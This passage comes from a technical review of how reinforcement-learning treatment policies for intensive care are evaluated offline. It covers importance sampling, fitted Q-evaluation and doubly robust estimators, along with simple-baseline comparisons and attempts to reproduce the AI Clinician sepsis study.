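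The rows do not all use the same definition. Gottesman's group and *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* counted the patients whose treatment the policy allowed. This count can never be smaller than Kish's effective sample size and may be much larger. The 67% is also high because a policy that permits more doses is easier to match, and the doctor still chooses among the permitted doses. The Salzburg share is higher than the Seoul share, probably because its trajectories were shorter, averaging about 7 steps against 17.

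An effective sample of 25 is too small to detect any plausible benefit. If mortality is 20%, the standard error of the estimate is 8 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 16 points in each direction. Lee and colleagues concede that their samples of 3 and 8 are too small to evaluate their policy "with reasonable certainty".

### Learning values from the records

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids importance weights. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return of a patient who gets treatment *a* in state *s* and is treated by the new policy from then on. The program goes through all recorded transitions and computes a target for each one:

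target = r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

Here *s′* is the next state and the sum runs over all treatments *a′*. A regression model, usually a neural network, then learns to predict the targets from *s* and *a*, and the improved Q is used to compute the next targets. Q covers one step of reward after the first round and one more after each further round, up to the end of a stay. The estimated value of the policy is the average of Σ π(a | s₀) × Q(s₀, a) over the patients' first states.

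FQE can learn from a patient who matched the policy for one step and departed from it for the next ten, so it uses far more of the data and its estimates vary less. But its training target requires a value for the dose the policy would give next, even if no doctor ever gave that dose to such a patient. The network then extrapolates, and each round of fitting passes the error back to earlier steps. A larger dataset with the same gaps will not remove this bias. Building a model of how patients respond and running the policy inside it has the same weakness. Gottesman's group used this method and got values that no real policy could reach.

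The doubly robust estimator (DR) begins with the learned values and uses importance weights to correct them. For one trajectory it is

V_DR = V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ × wₜ × [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

where wₜ is the product of the ratios up to step *t*, and Q̂ and V̂ are learned values, for example from FQE. The bracket measures how much better or worse the patient did at that step than the model predicted. If the model is right, these surprises average zero. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the surprises cancel its error. One of the two therefore has to be right, which is where the name comes from. A weighted version (WDR) normalizes the weights as WIS does. In practice both parts can be wrong, and extreme weights can make the correction noisier than the error it is meant to fix.

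### What all the estimators assume

All these methods need overlap, which means that wherever π might give a treatment, doctors must sometimes have given it too. Without overlap, importance sampling has no patients to reweight and FQE has to extrapolate.

The estimators also require the state to include every confounder. If doctors start vasopressors because of mottled skin, which the database doesn't record, WIS, FQE and DR will all make the drug look worse than it is, because the patients who received it were already sicker. Since the three share this error, their estimates may agree closely and still be wrong, even when the effective sample size is large.

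Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, replace the assumption with a limit on how badly it fails. The analyst decides how strongly an unrecorded factor could have changed the chance of treatment, using recorded factors as a guide. In a study of lung cancer prevention, for instance, a hidden factor is unlikely to matter more than smoking. A version of FQE computes the lowest value the policy could have within that limit. A policy that still beats the doctors in this worst case is a much better candidate than one with only a high central estimate.

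Their method covers hidden factors that depend on the past only through the recorded state, and they illustrate it on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. It does not cover lasting factors, such as a patient's earlier medical history or social circumstances, and the bias they cause can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In intensive care, chronic illness that the state leaves out would be an example of a lasting factor.

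### Four estimators on 50 splits

Gottesman's group compared per-decision importance sampling and doubly robust (DR) estimation, each with and without normalized weights. They randomly split their sepsis data 50 times, each time learning a policy on 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the other 20%. They used the same 750 clusters to define the states in every split, so the results do not reflect the variation that re-clustering would add.

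Without normalization, both estimators produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The normalized versions gave believable values, but Gottesman and colleagues warn against putting much trust in them, because normalization hides the shortage of matching patients without fixing it.

The two normalized estimators had roughly the same average, but WDR varied less. With WDR, the learned policy seemed better than the doctors because the middle half of its 50 estimates lay above the doctors' average. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, the spread was wider and the advantage disappeared. WDR gets its stability partly from a model of the patients, and the group's model was far too optimistic, so the apparent benefit may come from the model. Per-decision sampling was also flawed, since it ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others.

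This experiment dates from 2018 and used a simple learning method. Newer methods keep policies closer to what doctors did, which should help with overlap, but the estimators are the same. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports estimates from a patient model, FQE, WIS and WDR because each trades bias against variance differently. That is good practice, though the four estimates are only useful if the paper also explains which one to believe when they conflict.

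### Estimating what the doctors would have done

Importance weights have μ in the denominator, so their accuracy depends on the model that predicts the doctor's dose. The model must be calibrated, meaning that doctors give a dose in 30% of the cases where the model assigns it a 30% probability. Good discrimination, such as the AUROC of 0.814 that Sun and Tang reported for 4-hour steps, does not guarantee calibration.

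Small errors matter because they compound when the ratios are multiplied together to form a weight. If the true probability is 0.50 and the model gives 0.44 at every step, each ratio is 14% too large, and after 15 steps the weight is almost seven times too large. WIS would cancel an error that was the same for every patient, but the errors differ between patients.

*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) reports that an average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could shift the WIS result by more than 50% in a simulated navigation task with five actions and 15 steps.

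They then compared four models of the doctors' behaviour on sepsis records, using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between doses to make two distributions equal. All four models had larger errors for the sickest patients, for whom dosing decisions matter most, than for the least sick. For patients with SOFA scores of 14 or more, the distance from the reference was 0.426 for a neural network, 0.356 for logistic regression, 0.337 for a random forest and 0.199 for a nearest-neighbour model, which counts what doctors gave to the most similar patients. For the least sick patients, the neural network's distance was 0.213 and the nearest-neighbour model's was 0.129.

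The reference came from the nearest neighbours of each test patient, which favours the nearest-neighbour model. Raghu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. They split the patients into two groups, treated the doctors' behaviour in the first group as the "new" policy, estimated its value from the second group, and compared the estimate with the first group's actual returns. With WIS, the mean squared error on a random split was 2.48 for the nearest-neighbour model and 4.04 for the neural network. When the first group contained only patients who never received vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

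With the weighted doubly robust estimator, the choice of behaviour model made almost no difference. On the second split the error was 3.90 with either model, because the result depended mostly on the learned value function. In that case the weights did little to correct errors in the value function, as they are meant to do in a doubly robust estimator. The tests were also easy, because both policies were versions of what doctors already do, and a learned policy usually differs much more from doctors' practice.

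### Choosing the best of many policies

A learning algorithm has many settings, and researchers often train dozens or hundreds of policies before reporting one. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* points out that the field has no standard way to choose the settings. If researchers pick the policy with the highest estimate and report that estimate, they overstate how good the policy is. For example, if 500 policies are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate will be about 15 points too high on average. In real studies, the errors are correlated because the policies are evaluated on overlapping sets of patients, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

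The AI Clinician group had a second database on which to test the policy it selected, but researchers who rebuild the policy from MIMIC-III alone usually don't. The replication in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) repeated the process over 500 splits into training and test data and kept the policy that scored best on its test set. Because that score was used to select the policy, it isn't a fair estimate of the policy's value.

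Using a third set of patients only once, for the final score, corrects for luck in selecting the policy, but not for bias shared by the selection and final scores. If FQE overvalues a rarely given dose, it will score policies that use this dose too highly, and it will probably do so again on new patients.

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested which estimator is best at choosing between policies. They used a sepsis simulator, so they could calculate each policy's true value. The simulated patients have four vital signs and may have diabetes, and there are eight possible combinations of treatments. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death. They trained 96 policies with different network sizes and training settings, scored them on 10,000 simulated patients, and repeated the experiment ten times. A rank correlation of 1 means that an estimator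 put all the policies in the right order.

| Estimator | What it must learn to score 96 policies | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | A separate series of value functions for each policy | 0.89 |
| WIS | One model of the doctors' behaviour | 0.74 |
| Patient model | One model of how patients respond | 0.66 |
| WDR | Everything needed for WIS and FQE | 0.64 |

WDR did worse than either of the methods it combines, and the policy it ranked first was sometimes more than 0.5 points below the best one. The learning algorithm's own value estimates were much worse than those of any of the four estimators, with a correlation below 0.3. All the estimators usually had a near-optimal policy in their top five. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using WIS, which needs little computing, to draw up a shortlist, and FQE to choose from it. With a shortlist of 24, this method chose slightly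 better policies than FQE alone and needed much less computing.

The simulated data suited FQE better than hospital records would. In the main comparison, a random policy had treated the patients, so every treatment appeared in all kinds of states and FQE seldom had to extrapolate. The same design left WIS with little usable data, because with eight equally likely actions, only two or three of 10,000 patients would match a fixed policy for even four steps. Doctors, by contrast, give a few doses very often and others almost never. The simulated state also included everything that had influenced treatment. The ranking of the estimators may therefore change on real records, although WDR's poor performance agrees with experiments on other tasks that Tang and Wiens cite.

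A newer simulation supports limited confidence in FQE. Frost and colleagues found its predictions reasonably accurate when insulin records kept their original timing, although they had seen it fail on windowed records. Such checks remain rare in medicine. Of the 50 healthcare studies the team reviewed, 45 evaluated their policies only on historical data, two used a simulator and three ran a trial with patients.

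### Changing the reward during evaluation

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, added a different filter, which they call cross off-policy evaluation. They used data from 1,118 admissions to Dutch ICUs to train policies that choose ventilator settings for COVID-19 patients. The reward combined short-term measures of breathing with final outcomes, including death and length of stay. Nobody knows how much each part should count, so they trained policies with six weightings and scored each policy under the five weightings not used to train it.

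The researchers trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each. One always took the action with the highest estimated value, and the other could change the current ventilator settings by only one level at a time. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in the first evaluation, and 44% of those failed when the weighting changed. Evaluating them with a single reward function would not have revealed these failures.

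This filter catches policies that depend on an arbitrary choice in the reward. It reuses the same patients, the same estimator (MAGIC, which blends importance sampling with a learned model) and the same model of the doctors, so a fault in any of these would affect every round. Overlap between the policies and the doctors' decisions was probably very poor. Admissions averaged 12.8 days in hourly steps, or about 307 decisions, and a policy that agreed with the doctors 99% of the time would match every decision in fewer than 5% of admissions. MAGIC's estimates must therefore have relied mostly on the learned model. One model whose policies passed both rounds was still biased against a particular combination of pressure and oxygen, which Roggeveen and colleagues noticed only by inspecting its values for each action.

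### When two estimators disagree

Pairing estimators is most informative when researchers check them against a known answer, and every study can use the doctors' own average return for this. In the dexmedetomidine study, for example, FQE put the learned policy at 0.390 and the doctors at −0.051 on the Seoul data, with narrow confidence intervals. WIS reversed the order, putting the policy at −0.475 and the doctors at 0.283.

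Patients developed delirium in 810 of the 2,531 admissions. If each of those scored −1 and each of the others +1, the doctors' average would be 0.36 before discounting, which is close to the WIS estimate and far from the FQE estimate. The same calculation for Salzburg gives −0.23, compared with estimates of −0.251 from WIS and −0.436 from FQE. Across the five parts of the Seoul data, the FQE estimates for the doctors ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, while the WIS estimates ranged from 0.270 to 0.292. FQE's narrow intervals evidently did not account for most of its error.

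For the learned policy, however, the WIS estimate had an effective sample size of only three patients, and its interval ran from −3.197 to 1.222. In one of the five parts, the estimate was 1.086, although the best possible return was 1. A true weighted average of returns can't exceed the maximum, so Lee and colleagues presumably normalized the weights separately at each step. Neither method supports the claim that the policy prevents delirium. Lee and colleagues nevertheless emphasize the FQE result in their abstract, while calling for further evaluation.

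The check also exposes a problem in the sepsis study by Purwanti and colleagues. When DR scores the doctors' own policy, every weight is 1, and the corrections should bring the estimate back to the average recorded return. But the WDR estimate was close to FQE's and about twice the WIS estimate. Either the weights were not equal or something else went wrong in the calculation.

Some recent studies decide in advance how far their estimators may disagree. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* required WDR, with weights clipped at 10, and FQE to agree within 0.02. The policy failed with the original reward, where the gap was 0.055, but passed with a reward adjusted for confounding, where the gap was 0.007. A failure is a clear warning, but a pass is weaker evidence because WDR contains the FQE value function, and clipping the weights limits how far WDR can move away from it. Before clipping,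 the largest weight in the study was about 10¹⁵.

The same caution applies to *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, from November 2026. On MIMIC-III patients set aside for testing, the DR estimate of its policy's value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' estimated value (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), and FQE gave a consistent result.

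The design of the policy deals with overlap more directly than softening does. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes several doses, and a value model picks one of them. If the language model gives a dose probability *p*, choosing among *N* proposals can raise this to at most *N* × *p*, so the policy can't choose doses that doctors never use, provided the imitation is good. In the study, fewer weights needed clipping than when the value model chose from all 25 doses. But the limit applies to each step, and the weights multiply across steps, so they can still become large over a whole stay. With two proposals per decision and perfect imitation, a weight could reach 8,192 after 13 steps.

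## Do learned policies beat simple rules?

In evaluations on sepsis patients' records, learned policies do not reliably beat rules that no doctor would follow. In the largest comparison so far, one such rule, choosing doses at random, scored far higher than the doctors' own dosing, which casts doubt on the scoring method.

Simple rules are useful baselines because researchers know roughly how well they should perform. Random doses, or the maximum dose for everyone, should do much worse than doctors. The result of giving no treatment is harder to predict because many patients recover without fluids or vasopressors, but it should do badly among patients in shock. A model that imitates doctors should score about as well as they did. If an evaluation method ranks these baselines in the wrong order, the method is at fault. Ranking them correctly is much weaker evidence that the method works, since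 it can still misjudge two sensible policies.

### The zero-drug dispute

In the AI Clinician paper, Komorowski and colleagues compared the doctors and the learned policy with two baselines, a random policy and a policy of giving no drugs. One figure showed the estimated value of each across 500 models. Jeter and colleagues noticed that giving no drugs scored above the doctors in most of these models, and wrote that this "does not pass the smell test".

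Jeter's group blamed importance sampling and the mix of patients. Some patients die despite good care, which lowers the doctors' score, but these deaths hardly count towards the new policy's score if it would have treated those patients differently. The group also classed nearly two thirds of the patients as healthier, so a policy of doing nothing matches the care of many patients who did well.

Komorowski and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the zero-drug score. They replied that the estimator discards everyone who received a drug, so it evaluates only the healthiest patients. But they denied that this affects the learned policy. They argued that if it did, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

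An invented example shows when the estimator goes wrong. Of 1,000 patients, 600 are mildly ill and 5% of them die, while 400 are severely ill and 40% of them die. Overall survival is 81%. Doctors give the drug to half the mild patients and all the severe ones. The no-drug rule therefore matches the treatment of only 300 patients, all mildly ill, so its estimated survival is 95%.

Now suppose doctors left 4 of the severe patients untreated, and one survived. Each of the 4 has a weight of 100, compared with 2 for each untreated mild patient, and the estimate falls to 67%. Weighting can therefore correct for severity only if some severe patients went untreated. Even then, the estimate depends heavily on those 4 patients. It would be 97% if all of them had lived and 57% if all had died.

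In defending the learned policy, Komorowski confuses how it was learned with how it was scored. His group used weighted importance sampling to score the candidate policies only after policy iteration had fixed their doses, so the doses can't show whether the score is biased. That depends on which patients happened to be treated as the policy recommends, and there may have been few of them. The group reported that more than 5% of recorded decisions matched the recommended dose in 513 of the 750 states, which means that 5% or fewer matched in the other 237. For comparison, each of the 25 doses would account for 4% of decisions if doctors used them all equally often.

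Jeter's account also wrongly describes the weights as favouring patients with good outcomes. A weight depends only on the treatment probabilities, so a matching patient who dies counts as much as one who survives. Jeter's own experiment also suggests that healthy, untreated patients explain only part of the learned policies' advantage. It included only patients who had received both drugs, and the best learned policy still scored 40, against 15 to 20 for the doctors. That policy was the best of 500, however, so luck probably accounts for some of the gap.

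A third explanation is unrecorded severity, which would apply even if there were plenty of matching patients. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because the most heavily treated patients are also the most likely to die. This bias would lower the AI Clinician's score for its extra vasopressors and raise it for its smaller fluid volumes, so the net effect is hard to guess.

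Neither side published a description of the patients who counted most toward each policy's score, which would be the most helpful check. If those patients were much healthier at the start than the whole cohort, the comparison with the doctors would be unfair.

### Ten policies on the same patients

In 2024, Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on one set of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They largely rebuilt the AI Clinician's data but made three changes. They counted deaths in hospital. They dropped patients with gaps in the middle of their records, because the original data treated the steps on either side of a gap as consecutive. They also removed the current step's fluid dose from the state, since it is part of the action.

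They compared ten policies. Four came from reinforcement learning: a deep Q-network (DQN), and three algorithms designed to avoid overrating unsupported actions, called conservative, implicit and batch-constrained Q-learning (CQL, IQL and BCQ). A fifth imitated the doctors. The remaining five ignored the patient's condition:

- no treatment;
- the maximum dose of both drugs;
- an even chance of either of these at each step;
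- a random choice among the 25 actions;
- a random choice that follows the doctors' overall dose frequencies.

Luo's group scored each policy with five random seeds, three rewards and 13 patient groups. They used nine measures: WIS, three variants of it with resampling or capped weights, the doubly robust estimator (DR), and four measures of agreement with the doctors. This made 17,550 evaluations across all the policies.

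The table gives the WIS and DR estimates for the whole test set. The survival reward is ±100. Of the other two rewards, one uses SOFA with lactate and the other uses the NEWS2 warning score. The doctors' values are the average returns in the records.

| Policy | Survival: WIS | Survival: DR | SOFA: WIS | SOFA: DR | NEWS2: WIS | NEWS2: DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (recorded) | 61.54 | – | 9.47 | – | −4.39 | – |
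| No treatment | 84.29 | −0.95 | 13.34 | −0.76 | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum dose | −89.05 | −0.38 | −12.25 | −0.27 | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Random dose | 86.80 | −0.58 | 16.26 | −0.38 | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Imitation of doctors | 86.66 | −0.54 | 15.49 | −0.35 | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| DQN | 87.62 | −0.35 | 12.41 | −0.25 | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | 89.37 | −0.51 | 13.84 | −0.37 | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| IQL | 84.29 | −0.54 | 10.24 | −0.36 | −5.83 | −0.51 |
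| BCQ | 84.29 | −0.95 | 13.34 | −0.76 | −4.58 | −1.54 |

With the survival reward, WIS scores random doses 25 points above the doctors, and it scores the imitation model 25 points above them too, even though that model imitates the doctors. CQL scores highest, but its lead over random doses is less than 3 points, about the same as its variation between seeds.

The score of 84.29 partly explains this. It appears three times in the survival column and once more for the policy that alternates between nothing and the maximum. It equals 100 × 0.99¹⁷, the return of a patient who survives after 18 steps, the full 72-hour window, so each of these four scores probably rests on one such survivor or a handful of them. An estimate based on so few patients contains almost no information about the policy.

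DR fails in a different way. An imitation of the doctors should score near 61.54, but DR gives it −0.54, which would imply that about half the patients die. DR relies on a learned value function, and Luo's group found that this function poorly predicted the large reward at the end of a stay.

The two estimators rank treating everyone and treating no one in opposite orders. With the survival reward, WIS ranks the maximum dose last of the ten policies and far below no treatment. With every reward, DR ranks the maximum dose second and no treatment last or nearly last.

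The top-scoring policy also depends on the reward. CQL leads on WIS with the survival reward. With the SOFA reward, random doses beat all four learned policies, and with NEWS2, DQN narrowly beats random doses. A group that tried only one reward and one estimator could have reported any of several algorithms as the best.

The table omits the policy that gives each dose as often as doctors do, because its printed results do not fit that definition. Such a policy should sometimes agree with the doctors, but its reported agreement is zero, and its error in vasopressor doses is larger than that of uniformly random doses. Luo and colleagues emphasize that this policy beat every other on WIS with the NEWS2 reward, at −3.78. Omitting it does not weaken the case against the evaluation, since uniformly random doses also scored above the doctors with all three rewards.

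Two common fixes helped little. Capping the weights lowered the survival score for random doses only from 86.80 to 86.64. Recalibrating the model of the doctors' behaviour pushed more of its probabilities towards 0 and 1, which made the largest weights larger. Random doses then scored just below the doctors on the NEWS2 reward, but they still scored 86.00 for survival, and giving no treatment still scored exactly 84.29.

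These experiments test the estimators better than they test the algorithms. The learned policies used a single linear layer and about 12 hours of history, while the imitation model was a recurrent network, so policies with larger networks might rank differently. Random doses and no treatment involve no learning, so their high scores do not depend on the choice of network.

### Do some patients benefit more?

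Luo and colleagues also divided the test patients into 12 groups by how fast the NEWS2 score changed during the stay and how much it fluctuated. In one group of rapidly improving patients, CQL scored −1.90 on WIS with the NEWS2 reward, compared with −3.01 for the imitation model and −3.41 for the doctors. CQL also agreed with the doctors slightly more often than the imitation model did. Luo repeats these results in his doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), and recommends dividing patients this way to find those whom reinforcement learning could help most.

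The idea is reasonable, but these groups can't identify such patients. A doctor choosing the first dose does not know how the patient's score will change over the next three days, and the treatment affects that change. Grouping patients by their condition on arrival, proposed as future work in the 2024 paper, would avoid this problem.

Smaller groups also make the estimates less stable. Among patients who deteriorated fast and steadily, the doctors' average return for survival was 23.02. The WIS estimates were 93.72 for no treatment, −92.49 for random doses and −21.63 for the imitation model. The highest estimate, 94.80, was for the policy that picks at random between no treatment and the maximum. With 12 groups, three rewards and several estimators, some learned policy is almost certain to score well in at least one combination.

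Learned policies did beat simple rules in the thesis's simulators, where researchers can measure the outcome of every policy. In a sepsis simulator, the best simple rule (random, zero-drug or maximum-drug treatment) averaged a reward of −0.81, while the best learned policies averaged 0.17. After Luo added variation between patients, noise and missing measurements, the best learned policy fell to −0.05 and the best simple rule stayed at about −0.82. The simple rules' poor results in the simulator support the view that their high scores on hospital records are errors. But the algorithms learned by treating simulated patients and seeing the results, which no one can do with old records.

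### Agreement with doctors as a measure

Many papers also report how closely a policy matches the doctors' doses. One measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the predicted doses are right with how often the doses given were predicted. In Luo's comparison, the imitation model scored 0.31, while a policy of never treating, which uses no information about the patient, scored 0.20. Random doses also scored 0.20, although random choices among 25 actions would match the doctors' only about 4% of the time. The scores were probably equal because the program broke the tie between equally likely doses by choosing the first on the list, which was no treatment.

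Policies with higher estimated values often agree less with the doctors. With the NEWS2 reward, DQN had the best WIS and DR scores of the four learned policies, but its F1 score for agreement with the doctors was 0.06. IQL had the highest F1 score, 0.34, and the worst WIS score. Luo and colleagues argue that a policy with a higher estimated value than the imitation model should also agree with the doctors about as well as that model does. This standard is too strict, since a policy can improve on the doctors only by departing from them. Low agreement is still a useful warning, because it means few patients received the treatment the policy recommends.

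The AI Clinician paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the learned policy's recommendations. A rule of never giving the drugs could pass the same test. Sicker patients receive larger doses, which are further from that rule's dose of zero, so mortality would rise with distance from the rule even if the drugs had no effect.

Recent studies differ in whether they use simple baselines. In the insulin study in his 2025 thesis, Luo used naive baselines to choose among estimators, and he claims only that the learned policies performed comparably to clinicians. In 2026, the sepsis papers by Sun and Tang and by Purwanti and colleagues, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies*, still mainly compared learned policies with the doctors' score, which random doses also beat in Luo's data. Ren and Liao reported both agreement and estimated value in August 2026,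 and the model that did better on both cut its doses as lactate rose. Adding random and zero-drug policies to such a study would take little extra work, because WIS can score them with the same model of the doctors' behaviour.

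## What happened when others tried to repeat published results?

Researchers who rebuild published studies from their descriptions often end up with a different set of patients. For the AI Clinician, one group built its own version before it had the code, and another ran the released code. Neither recomputed the published score, but the second group found differences from the paper and a data-processing rule that distorts the learned policy.

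Rerunning a study means using the same code on the same data, which should give the same numbers. Rebuilding it means writing new code from the published description. If a rebuild gives a different result, the original may be wrong or the description may be incomplete. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) calls a successful rerun technical reproducibility. It distinguishes this from statistical reproducibility, where a result survives resampled data or new random seeds, and conceptual reproducibility, where a claim holds in a similar setting, such as another dataset. Sepsis policies already have trouble with statistical reproducibility, since Lu's group got clearly different vasopressor doses with new seeds.

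### Rebuilding cohorts from the text

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tested whether published descriptions are enough to rebuild a cohort in *Reproducibility in critical care*. They studied models that predict which ICU patients will die, an easier case than treatment policies because there are no doses or rewards to define. Among 328 studies that used MIMIC, they found 27 with such models and added nine from reference lists. They dropped six that used waveforms or did not report an AUROC, and two whose exclusion rules they could not reproduce. This left 28 studies with 38 experiments. Only three of the 28 studies had open code.

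The team applied each study's stated rules to MIMIC-III, which also contains the patients from the older MIMIC-II. They did not contact the original researchers, because they wanted to know what a reader could do with the publication alone. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest gap was 11,767 patients.

The table shows five of the experiments. Deaths are in-hospital deaths, except in the fourth row, which shows deaths within 30 days of leaving the ICU.

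| Patients | Published size | Rebuilt size | Published deaths | Rebuilt deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 1,400 | 4,741 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
| Medical ICU, stays of 17 to 500 hours | 9,683 | 18,396 | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| Adults with enough clinical notes | 10,202 | 21,969 | not given | 13.5% |
| First ICU stay, several exclusions | 10,066 | 10,696 | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| Sepsis, no missing data | 2,002 | 2,251 | 21.1% | 39.6% |

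Johnson and colleagues count the fourth cohort among their most faithful reconstructions, which they credit to a PhD thesis that describes it in full. The rebuilt cohort is close in size to the published one, but the published death rate is almost three times as high. For the sepsis cohort, the sizes differ by 12%, but one death rate is nearly double the other. Similar size is therefore weak evidence that two cohorts contain the same patients or that deaths were counted in the same way.

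The rebuilt cohort was larger than the original in 27 experiments and smaller in four. The other seven matched exactly, but three of those used a random sample of fixed size and four used a ready-made set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition. The larger cohorts suggest that the original researchers applied exclusions they did not report. Many papers did not state the minimum length of stay, the age limit or how they handled readmissions. Some studies of deaths in the year after discharge probably excluded everyone who died in hospital without saying so, perhaps because it seemed obvious.

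Even a stated rule for selecting patients can be ambiguous. "Medical ICU patients" could mean patients who were physically in that unit or patients under the care of the medical service, and some patients fit only one description. "Excluded patients with missing data" is less useful than "included patients with at least one heart rate". The change from MIMIC-II to MIMIC-III may also have contributed to the discrepancies, because the two versions take ICU admission times from different systems.

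Johnson's team then trained two standard models on simple features from the rebuilt cohorts. Logistic regression matched or beat the best published model in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did so in 82%. The team takes this as a sign that preparing the data matters more than researchers usually admit. That may be right, but the standard models often made predictions for different patients than the published models did, so the comparison cannot show whether the published models were good.

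### The AI Clinician without its code

The AI Clinician paper listed its code as available on request. Jeter and colleagues asked for the code and data on 31 October 2018. Komorowski's group replied that the code would appear on a website, and Jeter's group began writing its own version from the published methods. Komorowski and colleagues say that so many people asked for the code that they set up a public page, which went online in January 2019. Jeter's group received a link on 4 February, shortly before posting a critique. In it, they still objected to the missing code and mentioned the link only in a closing note.

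Unlike the original, the rebuild used 1-hour steps and a much smaller, sicker cohort, in which all 5,366 patients had received both drugs and 40% died. Komorowski and colleagues replied that using a small part of the data and a different model "precludes drawing any conclusions about the reproducibility of our results".

In the rebuilt analysis, the learned policy again scored well above the doctors. This is weak confirmation, because a rebuild that uses the same kind of estimator can repeat the original analysis's errors. If the rebuild had not favoured the learned policy, nobody could have said whether the patients, the time step or the new code was responsible.

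Jeter's group showed that following the published method can produce a high-scoring policy that leaves one patient's low blood pressure untreated. This is a good reason to distrust the score, but we can't tell from it what the published policy would have recommended for the same patient. The group's most serious objection, that giving no drugs scored high, came from a figure in the original paper and did not depend on the group's rebuilt version.

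Komorowski's team showed that its code was public, but that doesn't establish that the result is reproducible. Outsiders can run the program on the Imperial College London page only up to the final test, which requires the private Philips archive. Jeter and colleagues also doubted that they could recover the exact MIMIC-III cohort without more guidance on how to handle missing values and which of the many recorded infusions to count.

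### Running the released code

In 2020, Ji and colleagues came closer to rerunning the original study. They used the released code and, they report, the same version of MIMIC-III, but they got 20,090 ICU stays instead of 17,083. Microsoft, which rewrote the code in Python as *mimic sepsis*, warns that cohort size depends on the database version and says the original study used version 1.3. If Ji's group did use that version, the 3,007 extra stays must have another cause.

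The code also differs from the paper in its list of variables and its data window. The code's window runs from 28 hours before onset to 52 hours after, instead of 24 before to 48 after, which raises the maximum length of a trajectory from 18 steps to 20.

The code has 47 variables instead of 48 because it omits the Elixhauser index, a summary of a patient's chronic illnesses. Chronic illness affects survival and probably treatment, so the code leaves out a likely confounder that readers of the paper would assume it includes.

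Ji and colleagues wanted to see whether the model's predictions made clinical sense, rather than to recompute the published score. They simulated patients with the model's transition probabilities. Each simulation started in a real patient's state, followed the learned policy and drew one next state after another until the stay ended. The researchers then compared the simulated stays with the real patient's medical notes.

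They chose cases where the policy seemed unusually aggressive or the predicted outcome unusually good. One patient, who had pneumonia and stage IIIA lung cancer, died 12 days after the data window ended, after doctors and family had agreed on comfort care. In all five simulations the patient survived for 90 days, and in three of them the stay ended within 12 hours, which no dose of fluid or vasopressor could plausibly have achieved.

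### Why did simulated patients go home so early?

Ji's group traced the early endings partly to the way the code handles patients who are still in intensive care when the data window closes:

1. The code keeps at most 20 steps, or 80 hours, of each stay.
2. If the patient is still in the ICU at that point, it adds an artificial final transition from the last recorded state to "alive at 90 days" or "dead".
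3. The program counts these artificial transitions along with the real ones when it estimates where patients go from each state.
4. The model keeps no track of elapsed time, so it cannot learn that the artificial endings happen only at step 20. It spreads them over every visit to the same state, including visits on the first day.

Suppose doctors never discharge patients directly from a certain state. The records contain 1,000 visits to it, and 50 of these are the last step before the cutoff. In the model, every patient in that state then has a 5% chance of leaving within the next four hours. A simulated patient who spends ten steps in such states has a 40% chance of leaving, although no real patient left that way. Most of those who leave will count as survivors if most of the 50 real patients eventually survived.

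To test this explanation, Ji and colleagues simulated patients under the doctors' own policy, which should produce stays like those in the training data. The lengths of the real stays formed a bell shape, while simulated stays became steadily rarer as they got longer. Before step 20, the model consistently overestimated the chance that a stay would end.

Komorowski and colleagues had run a similar check in 2019 and called the results "very accurate". Across 1,000 batches of 2,500 simulated patients, mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. As Ji's group points out, averages can match even when the distributions differ.

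There is a hint of the problem in the published figures. Komorowski's group gives a standard deviation of 0.23 steps for the simulated lengths. This seems to describe batch averages, since the standard deviation given for mortality is about what chance variation between batches of 2,500 stays would produce. Individual stays vary more than batch averages by a factor of √2,500, or 50, so the simulated stays would have had a standard deviation of about 11.5 steps, compared with 3.75 in the real data.

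The artificial endings affect the AI Clinician's doses, because policy iteration favors actions that lead to survival, and the rule makes some actions appear to do so immediately. The endings do not directly inflate the published score, because weighted importance sampling uses recorded stays instead of simulated ones.

### Discharge on vasopressors

The model predicts that patients will leave intensive care while still on vasopressors. In some simulations, the patient went home within four hours of receiving them. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them for a while before discharge.

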